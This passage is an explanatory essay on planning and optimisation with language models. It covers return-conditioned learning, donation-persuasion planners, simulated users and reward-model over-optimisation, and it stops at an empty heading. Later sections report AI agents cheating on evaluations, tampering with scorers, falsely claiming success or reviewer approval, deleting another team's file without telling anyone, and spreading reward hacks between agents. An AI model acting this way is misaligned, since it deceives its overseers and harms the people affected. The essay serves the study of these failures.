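Decision Transformer, a 2021 method, asks a model which action to take to reach a given total reward. As *ACT* (2023) describes it, the program labels every step of each past episode with the total reward that followed. A model learns to predict the next action from the history and this label. At test time, the user enters a high reward as the label and carries out the action the model predicts. *RvS* (2021) treats this as one of a family of methods in which the label can also be a goal to reach. The method is appealing because it is simple: training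 is ordinary prediction and needs no value function.

People do something similar with prompts. Levine mentions starting a request for code with "I am an expert Python coder", which makes better code more likely by changing who appears to be writing.

### Why conditioning on success fails under luck

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The risky action gives only 1 on average. But every record with a reward of 10 contains the risky action, so a model asked for a reward of 10 chooses it every time. More data doesn't help, because the model is already right about which action appears in those records. The problem is that asking for a reward of 10 excludes the records where the risky action gave nothing.

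Predicting consequences avoids this mistake. It gives 5 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one.

Asking for a payoff of 5 would also work here, but modest targets don't always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles, one of which loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays exactly 1. When the records contain all three actions equally often, this gamble accounts for a third of the episodes that pay 1, so a model asked for a payoff of 1 chooses it a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average.

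In some cases, no target works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a good action usually succeeds but people rarely take it. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time and appears in 10% of the records, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Each then accounts for half of the successes. A model conditioned on success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

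They also prove when the method is safe. If each step pays between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance at each step that something unpredictable happens, α is the share of past episodes that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and a single step, the shortfall is at most 0.12. With ten steps the limit is 12, which guarantees nothing, since no episode can earn more than 10. Conditioning on success therefore suits tasks where the same actions reliably lead to the same result and the records contain enough good examples.

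Paster and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably reach the outcome it is asked for only if knowing that outcome in advance would not help predict how the environment responds to each action. A win at roulette fails this condition because it reveals where the ball landed.

Much of the luck in a conversation is in who the other person happens to be. Fundraising conversations that end in a large donation disproportionately involve people who were already generous. A model continuing a conversation that ends this way will tend to write what fundraisers say to generous people, and if it also writes the donor's lines, it will write them as a generous donor would.

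### Taking the luck out

Paster and colleagues fix the method with a system called ESPER. It trains one network to sort past episodes into groups that reveal the actions taken, while a second network checks that the groups don't help predict chance events. ESPER then labels every episode with its group's average payoff. In the example with payoffs of 5 and 10, all the risky episodes get the label 1, including the lucky ones. The highest label is now 5, and asking for it leads to the safe action.

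On three games of chance and strategy, scaled so that the best possible average is 1, the results were:

| Task | Conditioning on the payoff | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar problem, the choice between a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and a certain reward of 10. The system describes each past episode by a code, and training penalises the code for containing any information about chance events. At test time, the system samples many codes, estimates the average payoff for each and acts on the one with the highest estimate. *ACT* replaces the total reward with the advantage, or how much better an action is than the average one.

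All three repairs answer the second question by estimating what an action is worth on average, a step that conditioning on success had avoided. The principle, as Yang and colleagues put it, is to maximise over what the system controls and average over what it doesn't.

### When the forecast is wrong

The answer to the second question depends on how accurate the model's forecasts are. *Wall Street Tree Search* (Elbaz, Novik and Salzman, 2022) describes a planner that uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict states, actions and rewards. The planner runs beam search, scoring candidate plans by their predicted reward. It can therefore choose a plan whose reward the model has overestimated, particularly if the plan is unlike anything in the training data.

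Their remedy, borrowed from finance, treats each unfinished plan as an investment with a predicted reward and a variance that measures the model's uncertainty. The program gives more of its search to plans with a good balance of the two. In a simplified version, a plan's score is its predicted reward minus a quarter of its variance. A plan with a predicted reward of 10 and a variance of 16 scores 6, while one with a predicted reward of 8 and a variance of 1 scores 7.75. On simulated control tasks, this approach made the results considerably more consistent.

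A model trained on records can also misjudge cause and effect. Suppose staff send reply C mainly to customers whose account details suggest a simple fault, and the transcripts omit those details. Many of these customers would have reached a solution anyway, so a model trained on the transcripts will overestimate how much C helps. More transcripts of the same kind won't correct this, but trying C on randomly chosen customers would.

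### ILQL: a value for every token

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, built a model-free system of the kind Levine describes. (Levine is one of the authors.) Implicit language Q-learning, or ILQL, works like this:

1. Fine-tune a language model to imitate the recorded conversations.
2. Train an estimate Q(h, a) of the final reward if token a follows the text h. Where another speaker replies, Q averages over the replies in the records.
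3. Train an estimate V(h) of what the text h is worth if the system continues well. V leans towards the best tokens people used at that point, because training penalises it more for being too low than for being too high.
4. When writing, add w × [Q(h, a) − V(h)] to the log-probability of each possible token, then sample. The number w sets how strongly the values count.

Suppose two equally common tokens are worth 0 and 1. If an estimate that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too high, V settles at 0.9 instead of the average of 0.5. This optimism applies only to the system's own choices, while a lucky reply from the other speaker is still weighted by how likely it is. This is another form of Yang and colleagues' principle.

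Favouring good continuations matters when the beginning that can lead to the best text usually leads to bad text. In an example from Snell and colleagues, the task is to write a positive film review. Reviews that start with "The movie was" are mostly positive and those that start with "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative, but the best reviews also start with "The movie wasn't". A value function that averages over what people typically wrote next steers the system away from that beginning. ILQL can learn to choose it, because it scores a beginning as if the system will go on to write one of the good endings.

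The main dialogue test was a guessing game. The system asked questions about a hidden picture and lost a point for every turn until the answers identified it. In a harder version, it also lost two points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no", so it had to predict which questions would draw longer answers. The average rewards in that version were:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
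| Imitating all the dialogues | −10.85 |
| Imitating only the best dialogues | −7.48 |
| Decision Transformer | −6.70 |
| Values based on typical continuations | −5.91 |
| ILQL | −5.57 |

On the original version of the game, ILQL did no better than imitation, because the people in the records already played nearly as well as possible. Offline reinforcement learning is more useful when the goal differs from what those people were trying to do. These experiments used GPT-2 small, and the other speaker was also a model.

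### GDP-Zero: planning through simulated replies

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes GDP-Zero, a model-based system that tries to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. It needs no training and runs Monte Carlo tree search over conversational strategies, such as an appeal to the charity's credibility. Different prompts have ChatGPT suggest strategies, write the fundraiser's lines and write the donor's replies. To score a point in the conversation, the program adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and has ChatGPT answer several times as the donor.

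Each branch of GDP-Zero's search tree stores only the sequence of strategies, not the exact sentences. When the search returns to a branch, it can write new lines for both speakers, up to a limit of three versions in most of the tests, so the value of a strategy reflects several possible conversations. If the tree stored exact sentences, each branch would be committed to one simulated reply, and an unusual reply would distort everything after it.

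At the end, the program picks the strategy the search visited most often and sends the stored wording with the highest estimated value. With so few versions to compare, this last step may pick a wording that happened to get a favourable reply. Even so, it made the program's messages more persuasive in the tests.

With ChatGPT as the judge, GDP-Zero's replies beat plain ChatGPT's in only 50.7% of comparisons after five simulations per turn. After 50 simulations they won 59.3%, but each reply took over 12 minutes. Crowdworkers who talked to the system also rated it more convincing than plain ChatGPT.

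### PNLC: a critic that describes possible futures

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, moved most of this work to training time. Their method, planning with a natural language critic (PNLC), trains a small network to forecast where a conversation is heading, and a large model then reads the forecasts. The training has three steps:

1. Collect conversations, including unsuccessful ones. For the donation task, GPT-3.5 produced 2,500, with an average donation of $0.21.
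2. Summarise each stage of each conversation and convert the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Train the network to estimate how likely a given strategy is to lead from one stage to a particular later one.

During a conversation, GPT-4 proposes a strategy and generates four possible outcomes, two good and two bad. The network estimates the probability of each. GPT-4 receives the estimates, may revise its strategy once, and writes the reply.

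In one example, a donor said that donations were a waste of money, and GPT-4 planned to talk about the charity's achievements. The critic gave a probability of 0.11 that the donor would become interested and 0.58 that they would remain unconvinced. GPT-4 then switched to offering financial reports and outside endorsements.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on donors played by GPT-3.5, with instructions to be sceptical. A donor could give up to $2 after at most ten turns. The averages over 100 conversations were:

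| Method | Model | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| PNLC | GPT-4 | $0.87 |
| LATS, a general tree search, 30 simulations | GPT-4 | $0.78 |
| GDP-Zero, 30 simulations | GPT-4 | $0.74 |
| Plain prompting with written reasoning | GPT-4 | $0.54 |
| GDP-Zero, 5 simulations | GPT-4 | $0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning fine-tuning | GPT-2 | $0.36 |

The last row is weak evidence about reinforcement learning as a method, because GPT-2 is far smaller and older than GPT-4. Hong and colleagues also observed that the fine-tuned models often wrote nonsensical or off-topic replies.

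PNLC's lead over tree search is also uncertain, because the paper gives no margins of error for these averages. If donations had a standard deviation of $0.70, each average would have a standard error of $0.07, and the $0.09 difference between PNLC and LATS could easily be chance. The gap between PNLC and plain prompting is much larger. PNLC is also clearly faster than tree search. On the paper's other two tasks, a shopping site and a game of hidden identities, it took five or six seconds per decision, roughly a tenth as long as the strongest searches.

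PNLC's critic was trained on 2,500 conversations with this kind of simulated donor, which gave it an advantage over GDP-Zero, which had to simulate the donor from a prompt. A company with records of real conversations could give a critic the same advantage, but the experiment doesn't show how well a critic trained on simulated donors would predict real ones.

Two further tests removed parts of the method. When the critic gave only a probability of success instead of describing outcomes, the average donation fell to $0.53, about the same as with plain prompting. GPT-4 could apparently use the descriptions to work out what to fix, which it couldn't do with a number alone. When GPT-4 chose among five strategies instead of revising one, the average donation fell to $0.61. Neither test had the critic pick the strategy with the best chance of success, so we don't know how well the plain outcome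 rule would have done.

### How closely simulated users match people

GDP-Zero plans using a simulated donor, and PNLC was trained and tested with simulated donors. Such results apply to people only to the extent that the simulated donors behave like real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves airline and retail customers. Language models normally play the customers. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators on an index from 0 to 100. The index averages six scores, which cover the customers' behaviour, how often the agent succeeds and how the customers rate it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

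The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all their information at the start and seldom seemed unsure of what they wanted. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. The simulated customers also gave the agent higher ratings, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding people's by 18% of the scale.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. This complicates Levine's argument, which concerns models trained to predict what people type. Further training as an assistant changes what a model writes, and a model trained to be patient and helpful is bad at imitating an annoyed customer. But training models to imitate users hasn't solved the problem. The four specialised simulators in the study, mostly small models, scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

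Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They chose 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, and then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try them. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%.

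Part of the first gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 15% chance of success fails five times in a row 44% of the time, so some tasks labelled impossible were probably just hard. The choice of tasks can't easily explain the second gap, because the agent's average over all retail tasks was about 68%, and chance alone would tend to move a task's score up from 60% towards that average.

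The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when a newer Claude Sonnet model replaced an older one as the simulated customer.

Simulated users can also stray from their assigned goals. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, report that simulators fail to follow these goals 10% to 40% of the time. In one example, a simulated customer accepts a refund in store credit against its instructions. If a simulated sceptic stopped acting sceptical, any persuasion strategy would look good. Their remedy breaks the user's goal into parts, tracks each part after every turn and gives the simulator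 the result. This raised success by up to 5.4 percentage points, and further training based on the same tracking raised it by up to 14.1 points.

### Which simulator errors matter for planning

A planner needs its simulator to rank replies correctly, which is easier than predicting how often each one works. Suppose a patient request persuades 40% of real people and a pushy one persuades 20%. If the simulator doubles both figures, to 80% and 40%, the planner still chooses the patient request. If the simulator instead predicts 50% and 60%, it is more accurate about the patient request, but the planner chooses the pushy one.

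A simulator that is too cooperative can easily cause the second kind of error. Pushy requests have a downside when people resist them, and a simulator that never resists leaves out that downside.

Some evidence suggests that simulators can produce good rankings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users were too wordy and polite, and that giving them profiles of real users improved them. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), simulators with such profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Ranking whole assistants is probably easier than ranking two possible replies to one person, since differences between assistants add up over many conversations.

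Another approach is to train the simulator on data from people who faced the same choice. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, fine-tuned a donor simulator on 1,017 human conversations about donating to charity, along with the donors' personality scores and demographics. This data includes real refusals, but the simulator still has to predict how people would respond to arguments that no human fundraiser in the conversations tried.

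### User portraits

*UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed simulated users here. GPT-5 writes a portrait of each user from a set of personality traits and a decision-making style. In persuasion and bargaining tasks, the users can also resist, for example by doubting the charity or stalling. The researchers built 300 users for each task.

The planner extends the one in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It assigns a weight to every conversational strategy, then repeatedly plays out whole conversations with a simulated user who has the given portrait. After each conversation, it raises the weights of the strategies used in the best conversation so far and lowers the rest, so the next conversations resemble the best one more closely.

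With Qwen2.5-14B, UP-NRPA persuaded 98.5% of simulated donors and reached a deal in every simulated negotiation. The paper's headline gain of 56.41% is in the negotiated price, measured as the share of the gap between the seller's and the buyer's target prices that the buyer wins. That share rose from 0.44 with the best earlier method on the same model to 0.69. If the seller wants $100 and the buyer wants to pay $60, the price falls from about $82 to about $73.

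A planner that learns from the single best conversation can again be misled by luck. If it tries the risky action from the earlier example ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one attempt gets a reward of 10, and that attempt will be the best so far. In UP-NRPA, a successful conversation scores 1 minus a tiny penalty for each turn, so a strategy that worked once by chance can score as well as one that works every time. GDP-Zero is less vulnerable to this because it averages over repeated visits.

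UP-NRPA rehearses with a simulated user and is then tested on a user played by the same kind of model. The planner also receives a portrait of the user as an input, which it wouldn't have for a real customer. Human judges preferred its negotiation replies to those of the earlier planner, but they read the replies and didn't bargain with the system themselves. A stricter simulated test would use different models for the rehearsals and the customer, and would make the planner work out the customer's character from the conversation.

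## Optimising against an imperfect evaluator

A simulated donor who gives in too easily is an inaccurate evaluator. Selection makes its errors matter more, because each extra draw is another chance to find an answer it badly overrates.

### An overrated reply at the support desk

Suppose the support desk's model can also write reply D, which assures the customer that the fault has gone away. The model writes D 1% of the time, so A's share drops from 60% to 59%. D solves the problem only 5% of the time. The evaluator correctly predicts the success rates of A, B and C (0.3, 0.5 and 0.9) but gives D 0.95, the highest score of the four.

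This evaluator is wrong about only one in a hundred of the model's replies, so its average error on a random sample is 0.009. But best-of-N sends D whenever D appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

| N | D sent | Success the evaluator predicts | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 43% | 42% |
| 4 | 4% | 63% | 59% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% | 71% |
| 100 | 63% | 93% | 36% |
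| 500 | 99% | 95% | 6% |

Up to 16 draws, drawing more mainly makes C more likely to turn up. Beyond that, C is usually there already, and further draws mostly make D more likely. The predicted success rises throughout, so a manager who watched only the scores would see steady improvement while the desk stopped solving problems.

Over-optimisation means selecting outputs so strongly for an imperfect score that their true quality falls while the score rises. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

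Not every error has this effect. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the selected answer scores two points above average, its expected quality is one point above average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but stronger selection still improves quality. Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, think this happens mainly because selection favours answers unlike those the evaluator learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the evaluator may give high scores to answers that are far too long. They had seen this problem in practice.

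### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far one can optimise answers before their quality falls. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion weights instead. The gold model labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model's scores and used the gold model to measure true quality.

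They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in true reward closely followed these curves:

Best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 and about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

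Larger reward models and more training data both allowed more optimisation before quality fell, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger answering models gave better answers, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal scores from the small reward model, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in quality.

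These were GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights to find out how much the training data limits the gain. They trained small evaluators on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and tried up to 8,192 draws on each of 128 prompts. The best true reward at any N rose roughly with the square root of ln M.

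Their explanation is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in their simplified model, give no information about any other answer. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is on average at most about σ × √(2 ln 2M) better than a typical one. A divergence budget of K separately limits the gain to σ × √(2K), and the smaller limit applies. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the first limit by 37%.

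Real evaluators generalise somewhat to answers they haven't seen, so the formula is a rough guide. For the smallest evaluators, a curve based on ln M fitted about as well as one based on its square root. Either curve implies sharply diminishing returns from more data of the same kind.

### When wrong programs pass the tests

A test suite either accepts a program or rejects it, so a system can keep generating programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show why this can't make up for weak tests. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being correct and probability f of being wrong but passing anyway. The share of accepted programs that are correct is then

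p / (p + f)

however many attempts the system makes. With p = 0.10 and f = 0.05, it is 67%. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but don't make a passing program more likely to be right.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger test suites to find the false positives, the accepted programs that were wrong. Weaker models produced more of them, and some produced so many that they couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computation. The false positives were also worse written than correct programs, for example following naming rules less well.

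When tasks vary in difficulty, the share of accepted programs that are wrong grows with the number of attempts. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.50 and f = 0.01, and half are hard, with p = 0.01 and f = 0.04. After one attempt at each task, 9% of the accepted programs are wrong. After unlimited attempts, 41% are wrong, because the system finishes the easy tasks early and most of the programs accepted later are for hard ones.

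Whether to keep trying therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting programs does more good than harm only if more than 80% of them are correct. At that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the experiment, even if computation was free. Some models benefited from many more attempts at lower ratios, while it was best not to try at all when the ratio was high enough.

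### Models checking their own answers

Where no tests exist, the most convenient evaluator is the model that wrote the answer. But a model tends to make the same mistakes when checking an answer as when writing it, which is why performance levelled off well below coverage when models ranked their own answers in the experiments described earlier.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. Half of its wrong answers are careless slips, and half come from a misconception. When it rereads an answer, it catches 90% of slips but never a misconception, and it never rejects a correct answer. One check raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 60% to 73%. Further checks cannot raise it above 75%.

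In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues report that a model's skill as a judge is closely related to its own reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and programming. A more capable model is therefore usually a better checker, but its checks are likely to be least reliable on the problems it finds hardest. Liu and colleagues also warn that an evaluator's accuracy on a standard benchmark may not predict how well best-of-N works with it, because benchmarks mostly contain ordinary answers and best-of-N selects extreme ones.

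Asking a model whether it did a task properly is also unreliable, because it may have taken a shortcut on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

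Self-checking is still useful for catching slips, and further training can make a model a better judge, as with the proof-writing systems described earlier.

### Stopping early and penalising divergence

The simplest remedy is to stop at a moderate N. At the support desk, 16 draws give 71%, compared with 83% with a perfect evaluator. Finding the right N requires measuring real outcomes, because the evaluator's scores don't show where performance peaks. The best N also varies by question.

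A penalty on divergence limits how much probability a rare, high-scoring answer can gain. With the KL penalty from earlier sections, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(score/β), so a small difference in score can still have a large effect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a different penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It squares the change in each answer's relative probability, which makes it very expensive to raise a rare answer to many times its original probability. The best distribution under this penalty is

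π(y) = p(y) × max(0, (score of y − λ) / β)

where λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers scoring below λ get no probability, and above it an answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score. To sample from this distribution, the program draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of draws in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

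Huang and colleagues call this inference-time pessimism, because it treats high scores on rare answers with suspicion. With the best setting for each method, the support desk does as follows:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0% | 15% | 70% | 15% | 71% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.09 | 1% | 3% | 82% | 14% | 76% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.0445 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 81% |

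Pessimism does better here partly because D scores only slightly higher than C. If β is too small, D ranks first under both penalties, so this remedy also requires some real outcomes to set β.

The theoretical case for pessimism is that, with β fixed, its guaranteed level of quality doesn't fall as the number of samples N grows. Best-of-N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely, and Huang and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss grows with the square root of N × ε², where ε² is the evaluator's average squared error. Pessimism also takes less computation to sample from than a KL penalty. With this accept-or-reject method, the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with 1/β for a KL penalty, but grows roughly in proportion to 1/β for pessimism.

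In their experiments, pessimism had the clearest advantage over best-of-N when the reward model was poor. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, answered each GSM8K word problem 8,192 times. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while pessimism left it about the same. With the two strongest, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The comparison favoured pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

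The evidence for penalties during training is even weaker. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning did no better than stopping training earlier, although they cautioned that this result could depend on the settings.

### Improving the evaluator

Another approach is to combine several evaluators, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) propose in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. One cautious rule is to use the lowest of their scores. Suppose the support desk has five evaluators, each with a 50% chance of overrating D. If their errors are independent, the lowest score will be too high only about 3% of the time, because all five would have to overrate D.

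Training and running five evaluators takes more compute than using one, and this rule can reject good answers. C is also an unusual reply, and if each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of underrating it, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time. Evaluators trained on the same data also tend to share mistakes, and five that all overrate D are no better than one. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a score) but don't eliminate it.

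Scoring each step of an answer can expose a solution that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning. According to Liu and colleagues, step-by-step evaluators often choose better answers than whole-answer evaluators on problems with many steps, provided the step scores are reliable. They are expensive to train and run, because someone has to label or estimate the quality of individual steps. More checks also mean more false alarms. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it rejects 18% of correct ten-step solutions. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit noisy step scores.

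Developers can also collect fresh judgments on the selected answers and retrain the evaluator on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimisation into k such rounds adds b × d × ln k to the true reward, if the same curve holds in every round. Mistakes are easier to find among selected answers. About one in 100 random replies from the support desk's model is D, compared with about 63 in 100 replies chosen by best-of-100. Following up with those customers would expose the problem quickly, but some would already have received a bad reply.

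### Proof checkers and misstated goals

In mathematics and parts of software, a proof checker can replace the learned evaluator. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker verifies that each step follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues describe proof checkers as verifiers that produce no false positives. A checker may fail to confirm a correct proof, for instance by running out of time, but the system can then generate another. No reply like D becomes a danger as N grows, so more search can only help.

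The main difficulty with a formal checker is that someone has to translate the problem into its language, and the model has to prove steps that a human reader would accept without proof. Many goals, such as satisfying a customer, have no formal statement.

A proof checker also can't verify whether the formal statement captures what its author wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is short and valid. A search over many programs may well find this one first, because its proof is the easiest.

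The same gap exists for goals that people judge. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments measure the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Optimising only for persuasion does not penalise false claims, and models trained to persuade have become less accurate. Better evaluators don't solve this problem, because the score already measures what someone asked for.

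### Agents that cheat

Reinforcement learning also optimises against an evaluator, so it can reward exploits. An agent learning to program might get full marks by fixing a bug or by changing the test that detects it.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

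| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Three of the seven models are from Google, and their rates differ by a factor of almost eight, so training capable agents doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. The tracker measures what agents do but can't show which part of their training caused it. An Anthropic study from August 2026, also described by InternetUA, provides more direct evidence. Models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

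These rates depend on the scenarios and on what counts as cheating, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to cheat in real work. Cheating is also difficult to detect. The US standards body NIST searched past evaluation records for agents that had used information they weren't supposed to have. Its reviewers confirmed each case they reported, but NIST warns that the search may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting exploits in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

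### Errors in search and errors in training

A search that compares separate answers starts again with each question. At the support desk, each customer has a 15% chance of receiving D from best-of-16. Engineers who discover the problem can replace the evaluator, and the next search will use the new scores. But they can't easily inspect the bad answers in advance, because each one is generated only when a customer asks a question.

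Training can make a model produce an exploit by default. If the model writes 8,000 practice replies, about 80 of them will be D, and each earns a very high reward. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.01, the distribution that maximises the training objective gives D 94% of the probability. A model that reaches this distribution will usually send D on its first attempt, with no search. Replacing the evaluator then has no effect on the model's behaviour unless the model is trained further. However, developers can test the trained model before anyone uses it, and a successful repair applies to every later question.

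Exploits can also spread between agents without any change to the weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

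Evolutionary search and some other methods show a model its earlier successes, so a program that scores well by cheating becomes an example for later attempts. Vaid's results suggest that these systems should remove detected cheats from the shared record instead of just labelling them as rejected.

Neither route is safer in general. A search over 500 replies sends D 99% of the time, while a lightly trained model may rarely send it. The risks compound when a system uses the same evaluator for training and search. If training raises D's probability from 1% to 10%, best-of-16 then sends D 81% of the time instead of 15%. A separate evaluator for the search reduces this risk if it doesn't also overrate D.

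## Training a model to do the planning itself

When a search finds better answers than a model gives on its first attempt, developers can train the model on those answers. The model then gives similar answers without a search, and a new search that starts from the trained model may find even better ones.

Suppose the support desk samples four replies to each practice question, keeps the highest-scoring one, and trains the model until its single replies have the same distribution as those winners. If it repeats the process with the trained model, each new sample is already equivalent to the best of four from the original model, so the best of four new samples is equivalent to the best of 16. A third round brings this to the best of 64.

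| Rounds of training | Single replies that are C | Problems solved with one reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 34% | 61% |
| 2 | 81% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |

Three rounds take 12 draws per practice question instead of 64. The table assumes exact copying and a perfect evaluator. Reply D falsely says that the fault has gone away, and with the evaluator that overrated it, three rounds would produce a model that sends D 47% of the time without any search.

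### Expert iteration

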